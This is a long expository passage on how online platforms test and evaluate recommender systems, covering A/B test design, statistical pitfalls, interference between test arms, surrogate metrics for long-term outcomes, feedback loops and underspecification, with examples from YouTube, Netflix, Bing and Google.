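Companies use the same kind of test to set the weights in a ranking score. An engineer could raise one weight at a time and keep whatever helps, but this can miss the best combination. Haulk (2024), a data scientist at YouTube, gives an invented example in *Towards optimal experimentation in online systems*. Two settings, *x*₁ and *x*₂, start at zero and affect performance as follows:

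Performance = (*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − 3(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²

Raising either of two settings alone by 1 lowers performance by 2, but raising both by 1 improves it by 4. Someone who tested the settings separately would conclude that the system was already at its best.

YouTube therefore varies many settings together. In one study, Haulk's team changed 12 of them. Making each one either higher or lower gives 4,096 combinations. The team tried 256 of these and added runs that changed one setting or none, for a total of 290 experiments. In such a balanced design, each setting is high in half of the combinations and low in the other half. Comparing the two halves shows the effect of that setting, because the effects of the others roughly cancel out. The team then fitted a curve for each metric, searched the curves for better values, and could confirm the most promising ones in a new experiment.

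"Better" is easy to define for one metric, but YouTube has about ten main ones. Suppose two versions of the video app's feed have these effects:

| Version | Watch time | Satisfaction | Combined score, satisfaction counted once | Combined score, satisfaction counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.0% | −0.4% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| B | +0.3% | +0.1% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If the two metrics are combined into a single criterion, the choice between A and B depends on their relative weights. A constraint can remove the need for weights. If satisfaction may fall by no more than 0.2 per cent, A is rejected however much it increases watch time.

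YouTube uses both methods and then human judgement. Haulk writes that decision-makers do not tolerate big losses on any one measure, because different stakeholders care about different ones. The analysts therefore solve a dozen or so versions of the problem, with different objectives and limits, and choose among the predicted results. They find this easier than stating their trade-offs in advance, so they decide part of what counts as a good feed only after the experiments.

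Companies also differ in how strictly they apply guardrails. NetEase rejects any change that fails one, whatever it gains elsewhere. Kuaishou blocks changes that do severe damage, but sends those that do moderate damage to human reviewers, who can approve them if the benefit is large enough. Teams sometimes accept a small loss on a metric deliberately. *Looper* (Markov, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a Facebook system for building and testing models, mentions a team that accepted a slightly worse product metric during a server shortage to halve its resource use.

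### Whether teams are shooting in the dark

An A/B test can measure a change, but someone has to propose the change first. In *Why the Shooting in the Dark Method Dominates Recommender Systems Practice*, Rohde (2024) argues that teams have no sound way to do this. They train a new version to do well on an offline score computed from past data, such as how accurately it predicts which items go together. The new version wins the live test only if that score happens to track real performance better than the previous version's score did, and teams cannot check this offline.

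Rohde also explains why teams can't simply learn from past clicks which item works best for whom. In an example with 1,000 interests and 1,000 items, far fewer items than in a real catalogue, the best item for each interest gets clicks 0.9 per cent of the time and every other item 0.1 per cent. To bring the standard error of the difference in click rates down to 0.1 percentage points, the system must show each item about 10,000 times to people with each interest. There are a million such pairs, so it needs 10 billion showings, or a hundred times as many if it picks items at random only 1 per cent of the time. (Rohde's totals are smaller, but the paper undercounts the pairs.)

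Some of the evidence suggests that offline tests don't reliably predict how a model will do with users. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019), a review, found that in most studies that compared the two, the model that was most accurate offline was not the most successful with users. At Kuaishou, AI agents combined ideas from published papers into new models, and 104 of these beat a simplified version of the company's own model on public data. Kuaishou tested 22 of them on live users, where five improved the results and two were good enough to launch.

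Kuaishou didn't report live tests of the models that lost offline, so the offline scores may still have been useful despite this seemingly poor record. If only one in 22 of those models would have won live, the screening helped a great deal. A fair test of Rohde's claim would also try some of them on live users.

Other results suggest that offline scores can help predict online performance. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (Krauth, Dean and colleagues, 2020) tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. Offline scores correlated with online performance, but further offline improvements brought smaller and smaller online gains. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) found significant links between offline metrics and real clicks and sales in a live experiment at the German retailer OTTO.

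The strongest result comes from *Beyond Raw Engagement* (2026), which uses Netflix's logs to estimate how much viewing each row of titles on the homepage adds. Netflix then removed rows in 11 A/B tests, and the estimates accounted for 82 per cent of the variation in the losses it measured. But removing a row that people already use is a modest change, and the logs contain plenty of evidence about it. They contain much less evidence about a new model that would show people things they have rarely seen.

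Offline scores are least useful when a team changes what the model is meant to achieve. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* that engineers at YouTube can compare two model designs by their loss, as long as both predict the same thing. If a team redefines the reward that the model learns to predict, the losses measure different things, and a lower loss doesn't show that the new model is better. YouTube's AI agents therefore use a journal of past changes, with their offline scores and any live results, to avoid the kinds of change that have scored well offline and then failed with users. This is still guesswork, as Rohde says, but each live test adds evidence for the next guess.

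### How tests go wrong

The commonest temptation is to stop early. If a change does nothing and the team checks the result at ten evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant difference, it will find a false effect about 19 per cent of the time instead of 5. The sign of this mistake is an effect that shrinks when the test continues. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* advises teams to fix the sample size in advance and, if they must look, not to act on what they see. (Stopping a test that is clearly hurting people is another matter.)

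Checking many metrics causes the same problem. If a change has no effect and a team checks 20 unrelated metrics, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A team that also searches by country and age group will nearly always find an apparent success, but it will usually vanish in a repeat test. Kohavi recalls in a comment on the 2022 paper that Airbnb's search team used a significance threshold of 1 per cent instead of 5, and repeated any test whose p-value fell between 1 and 10 per cent.

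Even a careful company will launch some changes that do nothing. Suppose it tests 1,000 changes, of which 100 help. With 80 per cent power, it detects 80 of the good ones. Of the 900 useless ones, 2.5 per cent, or about 22, will look like significant improvements by chance. So about 22 of its 102 apparent wins, or 22 per cent, are false. Kohavi and colleagues make this calculation for several companies, using published estimates of how often each company's ideas succeed.

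| Where | Ideas that truly help | False wins at 80% power | False wins at 20% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

Automation could make this worse if it adds more weak ideas than good ones. Kuaishou's agents ran 100 live tests in three weeks and found ten changes worth launching. If about 90 of the 100 changes had no effect and the agents used the usual significance threshold, around two of the ten would have been due to luck.

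Tests also tend to overstate the size of real gains, an effect known as the winner's curse. In the video app's test, an effect must measure at least 0.069 points to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.05 points, every significant result will overstate it by at least 39 per cent. The overstatement is far worse in small tests. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test of a web page with about 80 visitors per version, in which 12 people responded to the new page and three to the old, a rise of 337 per cent. They have worked on tens of thousands of tests and never seen a gain anywhere near that large. The site would have needed 41,642 visitors per version to detect even a 10 per cent rise.

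A company can detect the winner's curse by adding up the gains from its launches and comparing the total with the gain over a held-back group. NetEase's nine reported launches add up to 10.83 per cent more time spent, but these are selected winners, and Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the sum as one overall effect.

Zhang and colleagues also describe how lucky results can accumulate before a live test. NetEase's agents compare each new model with the current best on past data, and the winner becomes the standard for the next comparison. If a model wins by luck, the agents build on a change that did nothing, and the record still shows steady progress. The software had an option to require a gain larger than the random variation between runs, but it was switched off. Zhang and colleagues can't say how many of the accepted changes weren't real improvements.

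Novelty is a different problem, because the effect is real but temporary. People may tap a new button just because it is new. Suppose a redesign adds 0.3 points to next-day return in a user's first week, 0.1 in the second and nothing after that. A two-week test would show an average gain of 0.2 points, but the lasting gain is zero. The team can detect this by plotting the effect against the number of days since each user first got the change. Regular users may also dislike a change at first and then get used to it, in which case a short test underestimates the lasting effect.

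### When the two groups affect each other

These calculations assume that what happens in one arm has no effect on the other. Rohde points out that this usually holds for a drug trial but is doubtful for a recommender. Some people have two accounts and get both versions. If a tenth of the people in each arm spend half their time in the other version, the measured difference is only 90 per cent of the true one. Friends can also affect each other across arms. If a new feature makes people comment more, their friends on the old version get more notifications and return more often too, which shrinks the difference between the arms.

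Interference can also exaggerate an effect. *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (2026) considers a ride-hailing company that pays drivers extra to work in certain zones. If ten drivers move from zones without the bonus to zones with it, the gap between the two groups grows by 20 drivers, though the city has no more drivers than before. The paper's method uses the test to evaluate the whole plan the company intends to deploy, including effects that spill over between places.

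A shared advertising budget can also distort a test. Suppose an advertiser spends $100 a day, which would otherwise be split evenly between the two arms. Under a new ranking model, the advertiser wins more auctions and spends $60 in that arm, which leaves $40 for the other. The test shows 50 per cent more revenue, but if the platform gives everyone the new model, the advertiser still spends $100. One sign of this problem is an estimate that changes when the platform puts a larger share of users in the test. The platform can avoid it by giving each arm its own fixed half of the budget.

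To reduce interference between friends and neighbours, experimenters usually assign whole clusters, such as cities, so that most contacts fall within the same arm. This makes the test much less precise, because with 7.68 million users in 200 cities, the effective sample size is closer to 200 than to 7.68 million. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) cites an experiment on Airbnb's prices by Holtz and colleagues that used clusters in this way. The paper is about tests that divide both sides of a platform, such as viewers and creators. If half the viewers can see only half the videos, the arms stay separate, but everyone in the test has less to choose from.

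The arms can also affect each other through the training data. Suppose the new version shows more unfamiliar clips and learns which ones people like. If the old version's model trains on the same logs, it learns this too, and the gap between them narrows even though the new version caused both improvements. Markov and colleagues describe a partial safeguard in Facebook's Looper system, which retrains its models nightly and labels every row of training data with the version that produced it, so engineers can keep the data separate. But a new version running on 1 per cent of users would then have only 1 per cent of the data to learn from, and might perform worse for that reason alone.

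### What the comparison leaves out

An A/B test compares users of the platform on measures that the company records. It misses effects on other people, such as a family that sees less of someone who stays up watching clips, or a voter who has never used the app but hears a rumour that began there. Researchers have used field experiments to study some effects that the companies don't report. The test can also miss a harm to users if nobody chose a metric for it, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that had done well in its A/B tests.

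Creators are even harder to study this way. While a test covers 1 per cent of viewers, a creator has almost no reason to change what they make, because 99 per cent of the audience still gets the old feed. After the launch, the new feed decides who sees their work. The Polish party that told Facebook its posts had turned mostly negative was describing its response to a feed that everyone had, so a small test before the launch could not have revealed the change.

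Keeping some users on the old ranking after launch doesn't solve the problem either, because they still see posts by authors who have adapted to the new one. If those posts are angrier, both groups get an angrier feed, and comparing the groups measures only the additional change caused by each user's own ranking.

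## Checking that a short test predicts the long run

A test of the video app might last two weeks, but the company wants to know whether people will still use the app in six months or three years. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities discussed this gap. Typical tests last from three days to three months, so companies extrapolate from them to the quarterly or yearly results they care about. Bing and Google both found cases where such extrapolation would have badly misled them.

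### Two gains that misled

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment at Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. These users rephrased queries that had failed, and clicked on ads because the ads were now more relevant than the results. As a result, they made over 10 per cent more distinct queries each and brought in over 30 per cent more revenue. Bing's executives had two main long-term goals, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by the company's own measures.

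To find a better metric, the Bing team split the number of queries into three parts:

Queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Suppose 1,000 people each use a search engine for ten sessions a month and make two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 raises the total to 22,000. If people then lose patience and come back only eight times a month, the total falls to 17,600. A short test catches the rise in queries per session but misses most of the drop in sessions. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's main metric. They wanted queries per session to fall, as long as people still found what they wanted. In a later experiment that Sigerson and colleagues cite, Bing deliberately made its results worse, and users gradually came back less often.

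Google studied ads blindness, in which people who have seen many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how they measured it on Google's search page. Comparing the old and new versions after three months would not isolate what users had learned, because the difference would also include the immediate effect of seeing different ads that day. That effect is usually much larger, and it changes with the seasons and other updates to the system.

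They therefore compared two groups that saw the new version on the same day. One group had been seeing it for weeks, while the researchers picked the other afresh each day from people who normally saw the old version. Any difference in how readily the two groups clicked had to come from their past experience. When the treatment ended after about three months, the researchers also showed the original test and control groups identical ads and compared their clicks again.

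For ten changes to the number or ranking of ads, users' readiness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve:

Learned change after *t* days = *L* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*T*))

Here *L* is the eventual change and *T* sets how slowly users learn. In an invented example, a search engine shows 10 per cent more ads, which at first raises revenue by 10 per cent, and *L* is −12 per cent and *T* is 60 days.

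| Day | Readiness to click | Revenue compared with the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | +10.0% |
| 14 | −2.5% | +7.3% |
| 90 | −9.3% | −0.3% |
| 180 | −11.4% | −2.5% |
| Eventually | −12.0% | −3.2% |

Anyone who stopped the test after two weeks would launch a change that starts to lose money on about day 85. Google found strong learning effects on smartphones, and over two years it cut the number of ads in mobile search by about half. Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business.

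The study identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser, and people who keep their cookies for months may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because ad quality predicted which way users' behaviour would move. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) measures that quality by how relevant an ad is and how good the page it links to is. It's hard to see why a bias from cookies would vary with either.

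Most of the workshop's participants thought that such reversals were rare, and Microsoft's experimenters could not find a statistically significant effect that later became significant in the opposite direction. Much more often, an effect keeps its sign but changes size. At Pinterest, a change to badges raised the number of daily users by 7 per cent at first and by 2.5 per cent later.

Sigerson and colleagues list some exceptions, including aggressive charging in games and changes to content quality. For example, Facebook switched off several quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4 per cent more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. Reversals may also be more common than the recorded cases, since companies stop tests that look obviously bad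 and never learn whether those changes would have helped in the long run.

### What a surrogate has to do

A surrogate is a short-run measure used in place of a long-run outcome to judge a change. The idea comes from medicine, where a trial may measure blood pressure because waiting for heart attacks would take too long. A measure is a valid surrogate only if, among people who were alike at the start and have the same value of the measure, knowing which version they received does not help predict the long-run outcome.

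*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) separates this into two requirements. The change must affect the long-run outcome only through the surrogate, and nothing unmeasured may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. A change is unlikely to affect the outcome only through a single measure such as minutes watched, so Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed combining many short-run measures into a prediction of the long-run outcome, called a surrogate index.

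To build one for the video app, the team takes past users whose behaviour it has followed for six months and fits a formula that predicts who stayed from what they did in their first two weeks. Suppose it gets this:

Predicted six-month retention, in per cent = 30 + 0.5 × minutes per day + 4 × active days in week two

The team then applies the formula to both arms of a new two-week test. People with the old feed average 40 minutes and 3.0 active days, so their predicted retention is 30 + 20 + 12 = 62 per cent. People with the new feed average 42 minutes and 3.1 days, so theirs is 30 + 21 + 12.4 = 63.4 per cent. The team therefore estimates that the new feed raises retention by 1.4 percentage points.

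Suppose the new feed gets its extra minutes by starting the next clip automatically, and that this also leaves some people feeling they have wasted their evenings. They go on watching during the test, but over the following months 2 in every 100 users delete the app for this reason. The true effect is 1.4 − 2 = −0.6 points. The index still gives +1.4, because the regret lowers retention without changing the minutes or active days measured in the test. Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when the surrogate improves but the outcome gets worse.

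The team could account for this path by asking people about regret during the test and adding their answers to the formula. That wouldn't help with an effect like ads blindness, which has barely begun after two weeks. A permanent change also keeps affecting people after the test ends, so their behavior during the test can't account for all of its effect.

The second requirement is also hard to meet, because people with a lot of free time watch more and are more likely to stay, whatever the app does. If free time accounts for half of the link between minutes and retention in the old data, two extra minutes add only 0.5 points to retention instead of 1, so the index overstates the gain even if the change affects retention only through minutes. Randomising the new test doesn't fix this, because nobody randomised the old data. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) adds the assumption that the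 surrogates predict the outcome in the new test just as they did in the old data. That could fail if, say, a rival app had appeared in the meantime.

Indices have had mixed results in practice. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from an index were indistinguishable from the effect on actual 18-month revenue once the first month had passed. But in a 21-month experiment on the number of ads at Pandora, a music service, methods based on ordinary user data often misjudged the long-run effect and sometimes got its sign wrong. Sigerson and colleagues report that the workshop's participants were also wary of elaborate indices because managers want to know why a number changed and stop trusting one that nobody can explain.

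### Two weeks against two months

A simpler surrogate is the early value of the same metric the company cares about later. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested such an "auto-surrogate" on 200 past Netflix experiments with personalisation algorithms, which had 1,098 test arms. They used the first 14 days to predict each member's daily average over 63 days, and compared the verdict on each arm with the one from the full 63 days.

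The two verdicts agreed about 95 per cent of the time. The true figure may be a little lower. About 79 per cent of arms had no significant effect at two months and 86.5 per cent had none on the index, so the verdicts must have differed for at least 7.5 per cent of arms. High agreement is also easy to get when most changes have no detectable effect. Predicting no significant effect for every arm would have matched the two-month verdict about 79 per cent of the time.

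Of every 100 arms that were significantly better at two months, the index identified 65. The two-month results confirmed 79 per cent of its picks, and none of them turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter test is worth using even though it misses a third of the winners. Netflix would need about 50 per cent more tests to find the same number of winners, but a two-week cycle could allow up to four times as many tests.

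That is decent evidence for using two weeks of results to predict two months, but weaker evidence about years. The first 14 days also make up 22 per cent of the 63-day average they are supposed to predict, which guarantees some agreement. An auto-surrogate isn't always available, either. For example, a travel site can't learn much from two weeks of bookings by people who book once a year.

### Choosing a proxy from past tests

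A team can use a large archive of past tests to choose among proxies. Each test measures a change's effect on both the proxy and the north star. If changes that raised the proxy also tended to raise the north star, the proxy looks promising. Because the company assigned people to versions at random, differences in users' free time can't create this link the way they do in ordinary user data.

Chance can, though. Imagine many tests in which both arms get exactly the same feed. In some of them, one arm will happen to contain more enthusiasts, who click more and also stay longer, so that arm will appear to gain on both metrics. In others the enthusiasts will land in the other arm, and both metrics will appear to fall. Plotted together, these tests make clicks look like a fine predictor of retention, although none of them changed anything. In general:

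Covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of noise

Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. Suppose that, on some common scale, a survey score has a true covariance with retention of 0.8 and a noise covariance of 0.1, while clicks have 0.1 and 1.0. The measured covariance is the sum of the two, 0.9 for the survey and 1.1 for clicks, so the team chooses clicks. Running more tests of the same size would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice. Putting ten times as many users in each test would cut the noise covariance to a tenth, and the survey would then score higher, at 0.81 against 0.20 for clicks.

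Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, give clickbait as the classic example. Keen users click a lot and stay, but a change that merely adds clickbait won't make anybody stay. They propose randomly splitting the users in each past test. Data from one part is used to pick the version that would have won, and data from the rest to measure that version's effect on the north star. Because a surplus of keen users in one part doesn't predict a surplus in the other, the split removes both the shared noise and the winner's curse.

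They used this method on 123 Netflix tests to estimate how much the north star would have gained in total if a given rule had decided every test. The existing rule launched the version with the largest significant gain in the current proxy. One alternative launched the version with the largest gain in a new proxy, as long as either proxy showed a significant improvement. They estimated that this alternative would have increased the total gain by 33 per cent.

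The p-values for that improvement were between 0.07 and 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Netflix adopted the new rule anyway because the possible gain was large and switching took little effort. That seems a reasonable bet, but the 33 per cent is a rough estimate. With the split, the new rule looked about as good as a simpler one that used only the new proxy, whereas without the split it looked far better on the same data.

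### A noisy north star or a precise proxy

Splitting the users removes the shared noise and leaves the noise in the north star itself. Provenzano (2026), in *The Noise Is the Signal*, measured how bad this can be. Provenzano, who works at the online retailer Zalando, analysed 262 tests on one consumer platform, with a median of 2.25 million customers in each arm. The measure is reliability:

Reliability = variance of true effects / variance of measured effects

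Reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in measured effects across tests that comes from real differences between the changes rather than from chance. The north star was the least reliable of the 70 metrics in the archive, at 0.104. If true effects average zero and follow a bell curve, a test that shows a 1 per cent gain in the north star therefore implies an expected true gain of only about 0.1 per cent. The median reliability of the 69 candidate proxies was 0.759.

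The north star here was profit during the test and the four weeks after it, so the low estimate of 0.104 has little to do with waiting years for results. A platform that wanted to predict yearly profit would face that delay as well. The estimate is also uncertain, with an interval from below zero to 0.322. The interval can go below zero because the calculation subtracts an estimate of the noise. One archive can't establish what other companies would find, though Provenzano suspects that slow, important outcomes are generally hard to measure in a short test.

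Reliability is a different thing from relevance. The number of times a page loads might be almost perfectly reliable and have nothing to do with profit. Chou, Gray and colleagues give a formula that combines the two. If a company launches every change that raises a metric, and effects follow a bell curve around zero, then:

Expected gain in the north star is proportional to *r* × √reliability

Here *r* is the correlation between a change's true effect on the metric and its true effect on the north star. For the north star, *r* is 1 and the product is √0.104 = 0.32. For a proxy of median reliability, the product is *r* × √0.759 = 0.87*r*. The proxy is therefore a better basis for choosing changes than the north star whenever *r* is above 0.37, a fairly weak correlation. Larger tests raise this threshold because they reduce the noise.

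| Customers per arm | Reliability of the north star | Reliability of a median proxy | *r* at which the proxy does as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 million | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| 9 million | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| 36 million | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

A team can also combine the proxy and the north star. Chou's paper on blending them takes a weighted average of the effects on the two metrics, and moves the weight towards the north star as the test grows. In its example, a Netflix programme with 15 tests, the north star was plays and the proxy was clicks. About 60 per cent of the test arms had a significant effect on clicks, compared with 25 per cent for plays. With fewer than about 2 million members per arm, the best blend put all the weight on clicks. At 5 million it was 52 per cent clicks and 48 per cent plays, and at 25 million it was about 90 per cent plays.

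Chou's simulations also show that when a company relies on a proxy alone, larger tests more often lead it to launch changes that do nothing for the north star, because a large test detects even tiny real gains in the proxy. At Netflix, the blend had higher expected returns than either metric at every test size, but Chou calculated those returns from the same 15 tests that set the weights. Netflix could also observe plays during the test. Blending helps when the north star is noisy, but not when it takes a year to observe.

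All of this depends on *r*, which the team knows least about because it can only estimate *r* by comparing the proxy with the noisy north star. Provenzano found that removing the shared noise can make the choice worse. Suppose proxy A has a true covariance of 1.0 and a noise covariance of 1.0, and proxy B has 0.8 and 0.4. The measured covariances are 2.0 and 1.2, so A correctly leads by 0.8. After a perfect correction, A leads by only 0.2. The uncertainty from having few tests is as large as before, so the team would need 16 times as many tests to be equally sure of the order.

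The noise happens to favour the better proxy in this example, but with clickbait it favours the worse one. On Provenzano's platform the noise mostly helped. In simulations based on its 262 tests, the uncorrected figures ranked 82 per cent of pairs of proxies correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the most aggressive correction. When Provenzano removed the shared noise from the simulated data, the uncorrected figures ranked 60 per cent correctly. None of the individual differences was significant when Provenzano compared the methods on real tests. A team can find out whether its own noise helps by splitting its users in half and checking whether the proxies with the most shared noise also track the north star across the two halves.

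### Why some tests still have to be long

A proxy that passed every check on past tests can fail on the next one. Participants in the workshop generally agreed that a proxy learned from tests of notifications could badly mislead a team testing a ranking change. One participant described a form of Goodhart's law. Suppose that in past tests, people who were active on day 7 tended to be active on day 60. A team that has to raise day-7 activity could send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity would rise, but it would no longer predict day-60 activity as it had before.

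Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment. Even a few long experiments can test whether a surrogate works, though learning a surrogate from scratch takes at least as many as it has components. At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more. These tests are expensive, partly because the company must maintain an old version and withhold one that may be better.

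Long tests can also be hard to interpret. Engineers often keep improving the new version during the test, so the result after a year measures the effect of a series of changes, and the model keeps learning from new data even if nobody changes the code. Short tests mostly enrol people who use the app a lot. Someone who opens it once a month may never enter a two-week test, in which case the company would not measure how the change affects that person.

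## Tracing an unplanned outcome to its causes

A long experiment can show that a feed has changed how people behave without showing which part of the feed caused the change. Engineers looking for the cause should first ask whether anyone wanted the outcome. If someone did, a particular rule or setting probably produces it.

Some outcomes are intended, such as the popularity of a video that TikTok staff have "heated", which means pushed into people's feeds until it has a chosen number of views. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy cite leaked documents about this practice in their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

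Other outcomes are foreseen but not intended. In early 2021 Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to find and demote them, as Narayanan recounts in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The model worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker version. Presumably nobody at Facebook wanted the bad posts that the weaker version let through, but the people who chose it could foresee them.

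An outcome can also be unforeseen. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe a Chinese video app that showed some users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. Late-night use of the app rose by 14.75 per cent among those users.

The bad posts and the late nights were both unplanned. If a company learns of an unforeseen outcome and carries on, the outcome becomes foreseen, which can matter for legal fault. This could happen with skewed ad delivery, for example, once researchers had published their tests.

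### Learning from its own output

A feed learns from people's reactions to what it has shown them, which can hide its mistakes. If the model underestimates how much someone likes celebrity videos, it rarely shows them any, so it collects little evidence of the error. Luo and colleagues think the sleep reminders broke this feedback loop by accident.

The app, which has over 400 million daily users, ran the campaign for about a week in spring 2022 with 28 celebrities. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a small bonus to the reminders' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users, until each had received a reminder. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Besides the rise in late-night use, total use rose by 2.18 per cent during the campaign. Use stayed higher for weeks after the bonus ended, and the app kept recommending more celebrity content to these users.

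The random assignment makes it fairly clear that the campaign raised usage, but the explanation is less certain. Only 18.5 per cent of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2.3 per cent of the control group. If the 14.75 per cent increase is an average over the whole treatment group, as in the study's main method, then the extra 16 per cent who got a reminder must have added an average of about 90 per cent of an average user's late-night time. People who are awake at 3 a.m. use the app at night more than average, but that is still a large increase to attribute to one short clip. Luo and colleagues also infer what the model learned from changes in its recommendations, without examining the model itself.

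Loops can also concentrate what people consume. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of shopping and music listening, starting from the records of 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Each simulated person either took an item from the recommender's top 20 or chose independently, and the recommender retrained every month. The paper measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and close to 1 if a few items take nearly all the sales. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed the recommendations and 0.95 when everybody always did. It changed much less on the Last.fm data, so the effect of this kind of loop can differ between markets.

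Each person's choices also became less varied over the two years, however much they relied on the recommender. Barlacchi and colleagues attribute this to the loop, but it also happened to simulated people who never followed a recommendation. In the simulation, people who choose independently draw 40 per cent of their options from what they have bought most often, which could account for some of the narrowing.

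### Creators and users adapt

A test before launch can miss how creators will respond to a change. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a new thumbnail format that a platform launched in two phases. An A/B test before each launch found no significant effect on key metrics, but the metrics improved after each launch. Creators may have remade their thumbnails to suit the format, or the model may have learned to favour videos that looked good in it. The paper describes both explanations as plausible, but the results don't show whether one or both caused the improvement.

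A platform could also use this response deliberately, according to *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a theoretical paper. In its model, the platform commits to a rule for recommending videos, and creators then decide how much effort to put in. Creators have little reason to improve their videos if the rule ignores quality, but a minimum quality standard gives them one. The platform may even show some people videos that aren't worth their time, because their attention encourages creators to make better videos, which other viewers value more.

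Creators also respond to uncertainty about which videos will succeed. Narayanan cites a 2022 study in which a TikTok account's most viewed video was on average 64 times as popular as its median one. Creators may therefore post more videos, even at lower quality, so that a few do well each month. This can fill the feed with hurried videos, even though no designer intended it.

Users also adapt to the recommendation system. Edelson, Haugen and McCoy note that some users say they have "poisoned" their YouTube recommendations by watching a few videos they wouldn't normally watch. Someone who worries about this may skip a video they would like to see, and the model then learns from a choice that misrepresents their taste.

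### Changes that interact and add up

Even without a feedback loop, the parts of a system depend on one another. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, calls this entanglement and sums it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If engineers change one input to a model, training may give every other input a different weight.

Suppose the video app has a classifier that estimates the chance that a clip's title is misleading, but its estimates are twice as high as they should be. The ranking model has learned to compensate by subtracting the estimate from a clip's score once instead of twice. For a clip with a true chance of 0.1, the classifier outputs 0.2 and the ranking model correctly subtracts 0.2. When the classifier's team fixes the error, the classifier outputs 0.1, the ranking model subtracts only 0.1, and misleading clips rise in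 the feed until the ranking model is retrained. An engineer who searches that week's changes for a mistake won't find one, because the change that caused the rise was a correction.

Sculley and colleagues at Google warn that even improvements to an input can cause this kind of damage. The classifier's team may not know that the ranking model uses its output. They argue from engineering experience and don't measure how often such failures happen.

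Separate improvements can also have a combined effect that nobody planned. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that followed 8.5 million Netflix subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommendation system as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement that Netflix launched during that time. Netflix had tested each change separately and had designed none of them to favour either popular or less popular titles. Together, the changes moved recommendations away from the most popular 5 per cent of titles, mainly towards moderately popular ones. A standard index of concentration, the sum of titles' squared shares, fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for plays.

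Aridor and colleagues, all Netflix employees at the time, suggest that a recommender recommends hits when it can't predict what someone wants, and that better models do this less often. Total viewing rose by 0.37 per cent, so the shift away from hits seems to have suited members, though perhaps not the companies that make hits.

### Equal scores, different models

Two models trained with the same code on the same data can still behave differently. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on ordinary test data but differ in other ways.

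One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, cases grow at a rate of *β* − 1/*D*, where *β* is the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* is the number of days they stay infectious. The growth rate is 0.3 a day if *β* is 0.5 and *D* is 5, and also if *β* is 0.4 and *D* is 10, so both pairs of values fit early case counts equally well. But the model predicts that about 23 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 40 per cent with the second.

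D'Amour and colleagues also trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. All of them identified about 75.9 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, with a standard deviation between models of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Every model did worse on these photographs, but some dropped much further than others, and scores on the ordinary test did little to predict which ones.

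Similar differences appear in lists of recommendations. *From Benchmarks to the Bench* (2026) tested models that suggest molecules for drug research. Models trained with different random seeds had nearly the same average precision, about 0.91, but shared an average of only 2.3 of their top ten molecules.

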